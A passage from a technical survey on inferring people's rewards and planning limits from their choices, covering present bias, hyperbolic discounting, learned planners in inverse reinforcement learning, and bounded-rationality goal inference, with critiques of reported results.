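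The variable must also change the future in a way that matters to the choice. A firm that can enter and leave a market for free has no reason to look ahead, so its choices provide no information about how it discounts the future.

Another advantage of exclusion restrictions is that data can sometimes refute them. Without a restriction, every value of γ fits the behaviour perfectly under some reward function. Adding a restriction gives an equation for γ, and if no γ solves it, the restriction or another part of the model is wrong. A second restriction can also eliminate false solutions, because the true γ has to satisfy both. But a false restriction may also have a solution, and the observer then couldn't tell from the data that the answer was wrong.

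### Present bias and ordinary impatience

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) extended this approach to planners with present bias b as well as γ.

With two unknowns, the observer needs at least two exclusion restrictions. The planner must also be sophisticated, because the observer needs data on the later choices the planner expected to make, and a naive planner ends up making different ones.

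The method needs at least three periods. In the second-to-last period, the only future period is one step away and has a weight of b × γ, so choices there reveal only this product. One period earlier, the last period is two steps away and has a weight of b × γ². Comparing the two weights separates b from γ.

Abbring and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, only finitely many pairs of b and γ fit. In a problem without a fixed end, the limit is the square of the number of states. Their application to American households' margarine purchases has 120 states, so the limit is 14,400 pairs. It also has 3,400 exclusion restrictions, because the price of one brand shouldn't affect how much a household enjoys another. In practice, the parameters will usually be identified.

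Identification guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data, however, and these parameters require a very large amount. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people making choices over three periods, with b = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. The method recovered both parameters from the exact choice probabilities. But when they used the simulated choices and repeated this for 100 datasets, the estimates spread out along the curve b × γ = 0.4, so the product was fairly precise but b and γ separately were not. An exponential model fitted to data from the same planners gave γ = 0.40.

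The weights show why so many people weren't enough:

| Parameters | Now | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.8, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| b = 1, γ = 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| b = 0.5, γ = 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

A present-biased person and one with no present bias differ by only 0.04 in the weight they give to events two steps away. Abbring and colleagues report the same imprecision in the margarine data, but they omitted those estimates because they no longer had access to the purchase records.

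*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) shows how a deadline can reduce the possible pairs to one. If rewards stay the same over time, any change in a person's behaviour as the end approaches must come from having less time left. With J states, the proof requires at least 3J − 1 periods of data and enough cases where two actions or states bring equal current rewards. In one of the paper's examples, women aged 39 to 60 decide each year whether to work, and household income falls into three categories, so the proof would require eight years of data. It would also require assuming that a woman with a given household income finds work as rewarding at 60 as at 39.

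The estimates are again imprecise. Tsubota simulated a problem with five states and 16 periods, in which γ = 0.9 and b = 0.85.

| People in the sample | Average estimate of γ (standard error) | Average estimate of b (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.819 (0.288) | 0.795 (0.302) |
| 10,000 | 0.890 (0.152) | 0.830 (0.197) |

Tsubota describes this as good performance, and the estimates move towards the true values. But even with 10,000 people, a typical estimate of b is less than one standard error from 1, so we can't conclude from it that these people are present-biased. Reducing the standard error of b to 0.05 would take about 155,000 people, by the usual rule that quadrupling the sample halves the error. The estimates of the reward function were much more precise, with standard errors of about 0.01 or less. This simulation was also a favourable test, because the search for the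 reward parameters started within 5% of the true values.

Partial naivety adds a third unknown, the expected bias b̂. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang introduced such a model in 2015 and used exclusion restrictions to study present bias in women's decisions about whether to get mammograms. They also offered a general proof that such restrictions identify the parameters. In a 2020 comment, Abbring and Daljord argued that their main claim has no implications for identification in this model, and that their main proof is incorrect and incomplete.

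The mammography estimates may still be right. Abbring and colleagues think the model may well be identified, though their own proof covers only sophisticated planners. But without a valid proof, we can't rule out that quite different values of b, b̂ and γ would fit the same decisions equally well. Tsubota assumes full sophistication because b̂ depends on the choices people expected to make, which nobody observed. Asking people for forecasts, as Chaloupka and colleagues did with smokers, supplies some of the missing evidence.

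### Reversals and commitment

Abbring and colleagues conclude that exclusion restrictions are a poor way to measure present bias because they only indirectly capture preference reversal, its defining feature. They suggest looking directly for reversals or for a willingness to limit one's future options.

The classic example of a reversal comes from the economist Richard Thaler. Many people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. An exponential discounter would never reverse in this way, so the test works even if the observer doesn't know γ, α or how much the person likes apples.

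Noise makes reversals harder to see in choices. Suppose α = 2 and someone chooses between a reward of 2 and a reward of 3 one step later. When the smaller reward is immediate, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 and an exponential discounter with γ = 1/2 both wait 27% of the time. When both rewards are two steps further away, the hyperbolic discounter waits 54% of the time and the exponential one 44%. Both now choose closer to chance because discounting has shrunk the values. Only the hyperbolic discounter crosses 50%, and it takes about 140 choices to be fairly sure which discounter is choosing. With rewards ten times as large, two choices would usually be enough.

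A reversal can also occur without hyperbolic discounting if the rewards change over time. Someone who is hungry today may want an apple now and have no reason to expect to be hungry on a particular day next year. The observer has to assume that the rewards stay fixed, or test this by asking the same question on many different days.

Commitment offers are useful because a consistent planner with accurate beliefs has no reason to pay for them. In the gym, the sophisticated planner was 800 times more likely than the patient one to accept the binding package. This ratio depends heavily on α, though. At α = 0.1, the sophisticated planner accepts 52% of the time and the patient one 33%, a ratio of only 1.6, so a single acceptance may be a mistake.

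The observer can estimate the value of commitment and the amount of noise separately by adding an extra immediate fee f to the package and varying it, provided that the fee is in units of known reward. The sophisticated planner's log-odds of accepting are then α × (1 − f). This planner is indifferent at f = 1 whatever α is, and α determines how quickly acceptance falls around that fee. The patient person would need a payment of 7 to be indifferent.

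A refusal is harder to interpret. Patient people who don't want to exercise refuse the package, but so do naive planners and the poorly informed planners in Gabaix and Laibson's theory. If the person buys a membership and never uses it, they are more likely to be naive than patient.

### Goals, beliefs and attention

False beliefs require different data. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who says which of two short sequences of a robot's actions is better. The robot should reach a treasure on a grid quickly. In one sequence it takes a single step to the left, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. Someone who wrongly believes that the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge will prefer the step to the left. An observer who assumes this person's beliefs are correct will conclude that they value the left edge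 for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score a sequence by the rewards R along the way plus V, the person's own estimate of how well things will go from the final state. V can be wrong. The observer infers both R and V from the person's choices. When two sequences end in the same state, V is the same for both, so a choice between them depends only on R. Choices between sequences with different endings then reveal V.

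They prove that any R and V that fit all of the person's choices between such sequences will also rank complete futures correctly. Two of the proof's assumptions matter here. The person must give every step full weight, so the method separates goals from beliefs but not from discounting. The person must also believe that nothing in a sequence permanently changes how often they will be in each state later, which wouldn't be true of a sequence that ended in lung disease.

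A similar problem arises when someone overlooks part of a task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright, but the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it. In the paper's model, each feature of the task has its own precision α, and the demonstrations depend only on α times the feature's weight in the reward. If either is 0 for the laptop feature, the distance to the laptop varies freely.

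Their method flags the features that vary most between demonstrations and asks the person to demonstrate the task again with those features in mind. The reminder should raise α for the laptop without changing its reward weight. If the person then keeps the arm away from the laptop, they already cared about avoiding it in the earlier demonstrations.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot, naming the neglected feature raised the learned reward function's score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered the score by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first lowered it by 0.016. These effects are small. The experiment also didn't test whether the method can recognise when someone doesn't care about a feature, because the researchers had told all participants that all four features mattered. Outside the laboratory, a question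 about the laptop might suggest to people that they ought to care about it.

### Changing the environment or the effort of planning

If the observer knows the planner, a second environment can remove much of the remaining uncertainty about the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. In the gym example, suppose that half of the people who pay for a membership find the gym full and go home with nothing. With the original rewards, a sophisticated planner still values buying at −1 and buys 27% of the time. With the loan rewards, it receives the extra 20 at once but repays it only half of the time. Buying is then worth 19 − 20/2 = 9, and the planner almost always buys.

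Observing experts with different planning horizons can help too. Rawat and Rust also cite a result by Yao and colleagues (2024) that such observations identify both the experts' rewards and their discount factors, provided the experts share the same reward function.

In some tasks, the rules fix the reward. A professional tennis server wants to win the game, so an observer can give winning a reward of 1 and losing a reward of 0. According to Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues (2025) used these known rewards to infer what servers believe about their chances with different serves. The same approach can reveal how someone plans, but the observer has to assume that they plan the same way when pursuing their own goals.

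Time pressure can help separate a limited lookahead from discounting, if it affects how far ahead people think but not what they want. Someone at the gym's desk who has time to look two steps ahead values buying at 13 and almost always buys. If hurrying reduces their lookahead to one step, the value falls to −1 and they buy 27% of the time. If a hyperbolic discounter only becomes more careless under pressure, their lower precision moves the probability of buying towards 50%, but can't move it past 50% if they expect no slips.

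The observer can also keep the delay the same and change the number of decisions within it. Suppose the benefits of exercise always arrive the next morning. In one version, a gym member makes no decisions in the meantime. In another, they make three trivial ones, such as which locker to use. The hyperbolic discounter values exercising at −1 in both versions, because the delay is the same. A planner who looks one decision ahead values it at 14 in the first version and −16 in the second. In most of the models above, each time step contains one decision, so data from such problems can't show whether a person discounts delayed rewards or doesn't plan far enough ahead.

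| Kind of data | What it can separate | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward at several delays | The shape of D(t) from the size of the reward | Rewards of known size, or more delays, and rewards that don't change with the date |
| Commitment offers | Sophisticated planners from naive and from consistent ones | Enough precision that acceptance is unlikely to be a mistake; a refusal has several explanations |
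| Changed start states | Planners who act alike at the usual start, such as a sophisticated one and one with n = 1 | The same rewards and beliefs wherever the person starts |
| Several environments | Reward functions that fit equally well in one environment | A known planner, and actions with sufficiently different consequences |
| Tasks with known rewards | Beliefs and planning limits from goals | The same planning limits in other tasks |
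| Time pressure | Limited lookahead from discounting | Pressure that doesn't change what the person wants or how they discount |
| Number of decisions, with the delay held fixed | Lookahead measured in decisions from discounting measured in time | Extra decisions that bring no reward or cost of their own |

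## Learning the planner instead of naming its biases

The tests in the previous section can only compare planners the observer has already thought of. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid listing candidates. They trained a neural network to imitate how an agent plans, whatever its biases, and then worked backwards through the network from the agent's actions to its rewards.

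### What known rewards make possible

Any reward can explain the observed behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, so an observer who wants to learn the planner needs information beyond the behaviour itself. One source is a task in which the observer already knows the reward.

The smoker with α = 1 smokes on 73% of evenings, which fits a bad morning worth either −3 at full weight or −6 at half weight. If the observer also offers the smoker a choice between a known reward of 2 now and 3 half a day later, and the smoker waits 38% of the time, the log-odds of waiting are 3 × D(1) − 2 = −0.5. D(1) is therefore 1/2, and the bad morning is worth −6. If the smoker had waited 73% of the time, D(1) would be 1 and the bad morning would be worth −3.

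As in the tennis example, this works only if the person plans the same way in both tasks. Shah and colleagues assume this for similar environments, but they call it a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The assumption is also hard to state precisely, because a single function could contain a separate rule for every environment and still count as one planner. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah said that the code implemented the assumption by using one neural network for all the tasks and relying on such networks' tendency to learn simple functions.

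Sharing a planner across tasks doesn't rule out the reversed pair, in which the agent pursues the opposite of what it wants. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some of the tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

Rewards are rarely known outside the laboratory. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected reward. Unlike money alone, this would fix the scale of the reward, though people who misjudge probabilities may not value tickets this way.

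### A network that plans

Value iteration is a standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy. It repeatedly updates the value of each state to the reward of the best action there plus the average value of the states that action leads to. On a grid, each update involves only neighbouring squares, so a few common neural network operations can perform it. A value iteration network chains several of these updates and leaves the numbers inside them adjustable. Depending on these numbers, the network might plan as if moves never failed or give little weight to distant rewards.

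The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and returns the probability of each action in each square. Every operation in it is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any weight or reward would affect the mismatch between the network's policy and the agent's. Gradient descent uses this to reduce the mismatch in small steps. It can learn a planner by changing the weights while the rewards stay fixed, or infer a reward function by changing the rewards while the weights stay fixed.

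Shah and colleagues' network performed ten rounds of updates, which spread a reward's influence about ten squares, but paths around the walls of their grids could be longer. Shah told Filan that this horizon was probably too short for the network to express optimal planning exactly. So this method also makes an assumption about planning, because the network's design limits how far ahead it can plan.

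### Two algorithms

Algorithm 1 uses known rewards:

1. Train the network to reproduce the agent's policies in the tasks with known rewards.
2. Freeze the network, and find the rewards that make it reproduce the agent's policies in the other tasks.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes that the agent is close to optimal:

1. Generate random grids and rewards, and compute the optimal policy for each.
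2. Train the network to imitate these optimal policies.
3. Freeze the network, and find the rewards that best explain the real agent's behaviour.
4. Starting from this planner and these rewards, adjust both together to improve the fit.

In Algorithm 2, the assumption of near-optimality affects only the planner's starting point. How far the planner can move from there depends on the number and size of the training steps, which don't correspond to any stated belief about the agent. Filan asked why the researchers had not penalised distance from the optimal planner instead, and Shah agreed that this would be easier to control.

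Both algorithms return one planner and one reward function per task instead of a joint posterior, so their output doesn't show how many other pairs would have fit the behavior equally well.

### Twelve simulated agents

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that had a nonzero reward. The agent could move in four directions or stay still, and moves sometimes failed. Six kinds of agent chose the best action by their own calculations: optimal, naive hyperbolic, sophisticated hyperbolic, myopic, overconfident (expecting moves to succeed more often than they do) and underconfident. Another six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise.

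For each kind of agent, the researchers used 8,000 demonstrations, each consisting of the agent's whole policy on one grid. Algorithm 1 learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 was given no rewards, but used an additional 7,000 simulated optimal policies to set its starting point. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

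Shah and his coauthors scored an inferred reward function by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring the percentage of the maximum true reward that the resulting policy earned. Shah told Filan that this score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A score of 87% therefore doesn't mean that the inferred function is 87% correct.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann agent, then used it to infer every agent's rewards. Finally, they replaced the network with soft value iteration, an exact planner that uses a smooth version of the maximum so that gradients can pass through it.

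| Method | All 12 agents | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, agent assumed optimal | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network, agent assumed Boltzmann | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Network, planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Network, planner learned from a near-optimal start | 85.0–86.4% | 84.2–87.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact soft value iteration | 71.9% | 95.8% | 48.1% |

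The fourth row gives ranges because the paper is inconsistent about Algorithm 2. The text gives its result on the optimal agent as 86.2%, but the appendix table lists that figure for a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards alternately, and lists 88.5% for adjusting them together. The difference between the variants is too small to matter here.

On average, learning the planner did better than assuming one, but the two right-hand columns show that its advantage over assuming an optimal agent came entirely from the noisy agents. For agents without noise, learning the planner from 7,000 known rewards gave the same score as assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, even if the agent's route is odd.

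The exact planner scored 96.1% on the naive hyperbolic agent and 96.7% on the sophisticated one, although it didn't model hyperbolic discounting. On the ordinary Boltzmann agent it scored 8.7%, and the network that assumed optimality scored 8.5%. The wrong assumption about noise is therefore a more likely cause of these low scores than the type of planner.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network in place of an exact planner. This is a fair description of the results for agents without noise, where learning the planner did no better than assuming optimality and using the network lost about 9 points. But for the noisy agents, the learned planner beat the exact one by 44 points. An exact planner with a suitable amount of noise might have done well on both groups, but the comparison didn't include one.

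### Why imperfect agents can reveal more

With known rewards, the learned planner scored 98.5% on the noisy naive agent and 91.1% on the one without noise. This is probably because an agent without noise reveals only which action it ranks first in each square, while a noisy agent's action probabilities also show how much worse it considers the other actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar point about agents that are still learning. A learner that follows the Boltzmann rule reveals how it ranks the options it gives up, but a learner may never do so if the observer knows only that its average loss shrinks to zero.

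Systematic biases can also make rewards easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that in all three of its test environments, some irrational agents revealed more about their rewards than rational ones did, as long as the observer modelled each agent correctly. In the gym problem, for example, suppose the benefits of exercise are worth either 30 or 40. A patient member exercises in both cases, so the observer can't tell which value is correct, but a hyperbolic member with k = 1 exercises only if the benefits are worth 40.

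### Good predictions, worthless rewards

To test how much the near-optimal start helped Algorithm 2, Shah and colleagues removed it and adjusted an untrained planner and the rewards together. They also measured how often each method predicted the agent's actions when the rewards stayed the same but the walls moved. The table gives the results for the optimal agent. Random guessing among the five actions would be right 20% of the time.

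| Method | Reward recovered | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact soft value iteration | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.2–88.5% | 62.8–63.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted actions most accurately recovered almost no reward, while the least accurate method recovered the most. High accuracy is difficult for every method because several actions are often equally good. Even so, an observer who chose a method by its accuracy would have chosen the one with the useless reward function.

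Joint training optimizes only how well the planner and the reward function together predict the agent's actions. Suppose the inferred reward function places the best square one step east of its true position, and the learned planner always heads one step west of the square that the reward function ranks highest. Together they predict the agent perfectly, even after the walls move. But a perfect planner that received only the reward function would stop at the wrong square. More data wouldn't reveal errors that cancel out like this, as long as the agent keeps behaving in the same way.

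Shah told Filan that the rewards in these grids were roughly symmetric around 0, so a policy that pursued an arbitrary reward function should earn about nothing, as it did here. The appendix table also gives 2.6 ± 3.7 for all twelve kinds of agent. Since the agents behaved so differently, the identical figures suggest that either the score didn't depend on behaviour or the table contains an error. The alternating version, which averaged −3.9% without the near-optimal start, leads to the same conclusion.

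Starting near the optimal planner helps because gradient descent tends to find a good fit close to where it begins, and the reversed and shifted planners are further away. This choice of starting point is an assumption about the agent, although the program represents it only as a set of initial numbers.

### From behaviour straight to reward

If the network planner was the weak point, one solution is to do without a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards that produced it.

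They reran Shah and colleagues' test with 30 trials, using 5,000 tasks with known rewards for training and 2,000 for validation. Their method came close to the maximum for every kind of agent and always matched or beat Algorithm 1. They think Algorithm 1 loses accuracy because it has to approximate the planner first and then solve a second problem to invert it.

This makes the 2019 conclusion out of date in one respect, because an observer with thousands of examples of known rewards no longer has to accept the losses of a network planner, at least on the original test. But the new method has no equivalent of Algorithm 2, so it needs known rewards to start.

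Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their network's output approaches the average reward function under the posterior as the training data grow. The training examples then serve as the prior. Suppose that, among the training examples of people who smoke on 73% of evenings, half value the bad morning at −3 and half at −6. The network would return −4.5 for a new person who smokes as often. If three quarters of them valued it at −6, the network would return −5.25.

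Planning with the average reward function maximises expected reward, because a plan's expected total reward is linear in the rewards. With an average of −4.5, a patient adviser would recommend not smoking. This is the best single recommendation for the group, but it is wrong for those whose morning is worth −3. The average also doesn't show how much the possible explanations differ.

Schwarzer and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm was meant to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrations showed only an empty gripper reaching towards the goal. The researchers trained a policy on the inferred rewards and scored how close it kept the object to the goal, where 0 means no closer than at the start and 1 means at the goal throughout. The policy scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Three methods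 that imitate demonstrations or assume they are good scored 0 or less.

In another test, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its true goal, and the method still scored 0.93 on reaching the goal. This arm resembles the reversed planner, and the network could infer the arm's goal only because the training set included known rewards.

That score required 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, it fell to 0.50, and the score for a version of the pick-up task fell to 0.02. The inferred rewards were also sometimes wrong in states that the labels hadn't covered, and the policies learned to exploit the errors.

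The method assumes that new people behave like those in the training examples. It also doesn't produce a planner, so it can't show whether someone discounts hyperbolically or looks only one step ahead, and it can't predict what they would do in a new situation. All of its demonstrators were simulated.

### Between a fixed formula and a free network

Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between data-driven methods and known human biases, and much of the later work has taken this approach. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) give a general way to describe the choices involved. An observer picks a family of planners, fixes some of its parameters as a standard of good behaviour and learns the others. The fitted model is the member of this family that best represents the observed behaviour. A neural network is one possible family, but Jarrett and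 colleagues prefer small families with interpretable parameters, such as how biased an agent's beliefs are or how averse it is to complex decisions.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) changes the noise instead. Its model draws a whole policy at once, whereas the usual rule draws a fresh error at every step. A person who makes a mistake in one situation is therefore likely to repeat it when that situation recurs, and the observer can learn the habit within a single episode. The model predicted people's behaviour as well as imitation learning did, with far less data. But it models only behaviour, so a habit it predicts well could still be either a mistake or a preference.

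A more modest option is to keep the Boltzmann rule but let α vary. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually assume one α for all the choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets α according to the context, so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. This doesn't require a learned planner, but it uses less of the information in the choices. If someone usually chooses the longer of two answers, a low α makes the observer nearly ignore their choices, while an observer with a correct model of the bias could still learn from how often they choose the shorter one.

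Another option is to name one bias and use a neural network for the rest of the planning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) does this for attention, which affects what a driver responds to on the road. The paper combines a cognitive model of attention with deep reinforcement learning, and estimates the attentional strategies of artificial agents in real driving scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset.

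### Tests with people

The test closest to practical use comes from *AssistanceZero* (2025), in which an AI assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are about 10^400 possible houses, so the assistant has to infer the goal from what the person builds. To train it, the researchers first needed a model of how people build. They recorded five people over 18 episodes, with a blueprint on each person's screen, so the goal was known in every episode.

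They compared several models of the builder. One planned well towards the goal, one imitated the recordings, and one combined the two by searching for good actions among those that were likely under the imitation model. They measured prediction error as cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives a low probability to what people did.

| Model of the builder | Prediction error | Share of the house built after 5 minutes |
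|---|---|---|
| Planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation and planning combined | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built much more slowly than people do. The combined model predicted actions slightly less well but built at about the human rate. In simulated tests, the combined models also seemed to produce the best assistants.

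The researchers then had people build with an assistant trained on the combined model. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. This is good evidence that the whole system can infer real people's goals well enough to help them, but weaker evidence about the model of the builder, because participants didn't try assistants trained on the other models.

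Kim and colleagues inferred rewards from the behavior of people whose true rewards were unknown. They used public data from two earlier studies, in which 52 people crossed a simulated road and 47 overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function for everyone in a task, a separate policy for each of several planning depths, and a rule that mixes these policies according to the situation. On new episodes, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers'. A standard method with an unlimited planning horizon predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. Plain imitation, which infers no reward, outperformed both, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

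Adding planning depth changed the inferred rewards much less than it changed the predictions. The two methods' reward functions correlated at about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Repeated runs of a single method correlated only about as well, at 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88 respectively. The better predictions therefore came mainly from the more flexible planner. The agreement between the methods doesn't show that either found what the participants wanted, since both could be wrong in the same way.

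Psychologists have built much broader learned models of human choice. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes the best known, Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained further on data from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models, even on some tasks outside its training data.

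An observer could in principle use such a model as the learned planner in Algorithm 1. Many experiments tell participants how they can earn points or money, so the intended reward is known. The observer could then look for the reward under which the model predicts a new person's actions. But this would assume that people plan about their health or careers as they do about points in an experiment. The model might also predict well for reasons unrelated to planning. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and could use statistical regularities to fit almost any data. A model like this could predict that people will take the immediate reward without representing why they do, and its predictions might not change correctly when the observer gives it a different reward.

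## Fitting search depth and memory limits in larger problems

To measure a specific planning limit, such as a short lookahead, an observer has to simulate agents who have it. In the restaurant experiments, this meant computing a complete plan for every combination of parameters on a small map. One of the problems in this section has about 10^30 states, too many to compute a complete plan for even one agent.

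Most of the methods below reduce computation by modelling agents who plan only a little at a time, so the observer doesn't need to simulate complete plans. They differ in how much they assume about the reward, which may be known, one of a short list of goals, or unrestricted. A more restricted reward is less able to compensate for a wrong assumption about the planner.

### Agents that plan a little and then replan

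*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a while, follows the best partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm that first explores the states with the shortest estimated path through them to the goal. The estimate adds the distance from the start to a state and a rough guess, or heuristic, of the distance left to the goal.

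The agent examines a random number of states. After each state it continues with probability q, and the search ends the r-th time it decides to stop. With the paper's usual settings of r = 2 and q = 0.95, it examines 38 states on average.

The heuristic makes short searches workable. If the only reward is a gem behind two locked doors, a planner that counts only rewards within n steps has no reason to prefer any direction until the gem is that close. The heuristic gives it a direction, though sometimes a bad one. In one of the paper's mazes, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer to a blue gem, but it needed to collect two other keys first, so it never gets the gem.

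The observer tracks the agent with a set of particles, each combining a guess at the goal with a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends only the plans that have run out, then gives more weight to the particles that predicted what happened. A goal's approximate posterior probability is the total weight of its particles. Ten particles per goal were enough for the main tests.

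The table compares this algorithm with standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to compute a complete Boltzmann policy for every goal. It shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was three quarters of the way along its path.

| Problem | Goals | States | Correct, replanning model | Correct, standard method | Seconds per step, replanning / standard |
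|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 / 0.2 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10^5 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 / 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | about 10^5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 / 64 |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | about 10^30 | 87% | 5% | 28 / 1,069 |

The standard method did better in the smallest problem but no better than chance in two of the others, where it ran out of time before it had a usable policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version of it that was given in advance the states the agent would visit, which couldn't be done in practice. At the same point, this version ranked the true goal first 80% to 100% of the time, more often than the replanning model in every problem. The table is therefore good evidence that the new algorithm saves computation, but not that its planner is more realistic.

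A pilot study provides better evidence for the planner. Eight people judged the goals behind ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the replanning model's and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann model that knew the states in advance. The two models differ most when an agent turns back. Under the Boltzmann rule, undoing a step is a fairly likely error, so it is weak evidence of the agent's goal, whereas a replanning agent usually turns back because it needs something behind it.

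Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the inefficient paths in the table with the same planner and settings that the observer assumed. On paths from five real people, the algorithm ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem problem and 73% in the block problem.

In all these tests, the goal came from a list of 3 to 20 possible goals, and the observer held r, q and the search noise fixed. The method therefore allows for planning limits when it infers goals, but it doesn't estimate them. Later work has mostly widened the set of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes goals based on what the agent has done so far, such as the word "pink" when someone has stacked the letter i on the letter n. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, have a vision-language model write candidate goals for a robot as short programs.

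### The length of the search as the hidden variable

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, do estimate the limit. Their hidden variable is the budget n, the number of steps for which the agent runs its planning algorithm. An agent may use different budgets at different times, so the probability of an action is an average over budgets:

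P(a | s) = sum over n of P(n) × P(a | s, R, n)

Many planning algorithms are "anytime" algorithms, which build each step on the last and can return an answer whenever they stop. A single run of 20 steps therefore gives the agent's choice probabilities for every budget n from 1 to 20, whereas separate runs would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. Jacob and colleagues search for the single most probable reward function and distribution of budgets rather than computing a full joint posterior.

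Limited search leads to different predictions from Boltzmann noise. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of a mistake depends on how much reward the agent loses by making it, but not on how hard the right answer is to find. Jacob and colleagues describe an agent that chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue one. Limited search explains both choices with the same reward function.

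They tested the method on simulated agents in mazes, people describing colours and people playing chess. For comparison, they fitted a noise parameter in the maze and colour tests and a parameter that controls how widely the search explores in the chess test.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy with the comparison parameter | Accuracy with a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze agents | Free: the values of five exits | 20% | 44% |
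| Colour descriptions, grouped by players' skill | One of three colours | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour descriptions, grouped by difficulty | One of three colours | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess moves, grouped by player's rating | Known: winning | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The maze agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and the method recovered these almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors in predicting actions entirely to the inferred exit values. But the agents also chose partly at random, and no model could have predicted that part of their behaviour. If Jacob and colleagues are right, the observer inferred how far each agent looked ahead much more accurately than how much the agent valued each exit. The observer also had the advantage of knowing the exact form of the heuristic that the agents used.

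In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. With zero steps of reasoning, the speaker describes the colour literally. With one step, the speaker considers how a literal listener would understand each word, and might call a purplish colour "blue" because another of the three is more purple. The accuracy in the table is how often the model identified the intended colour from the words. The fitted budgets suggest that the weakest players spoke only literally, while stronger players sometimes reasoned about the listener.

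The chess model uses Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. Its fitted budgets were larger for higher-rated players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move.

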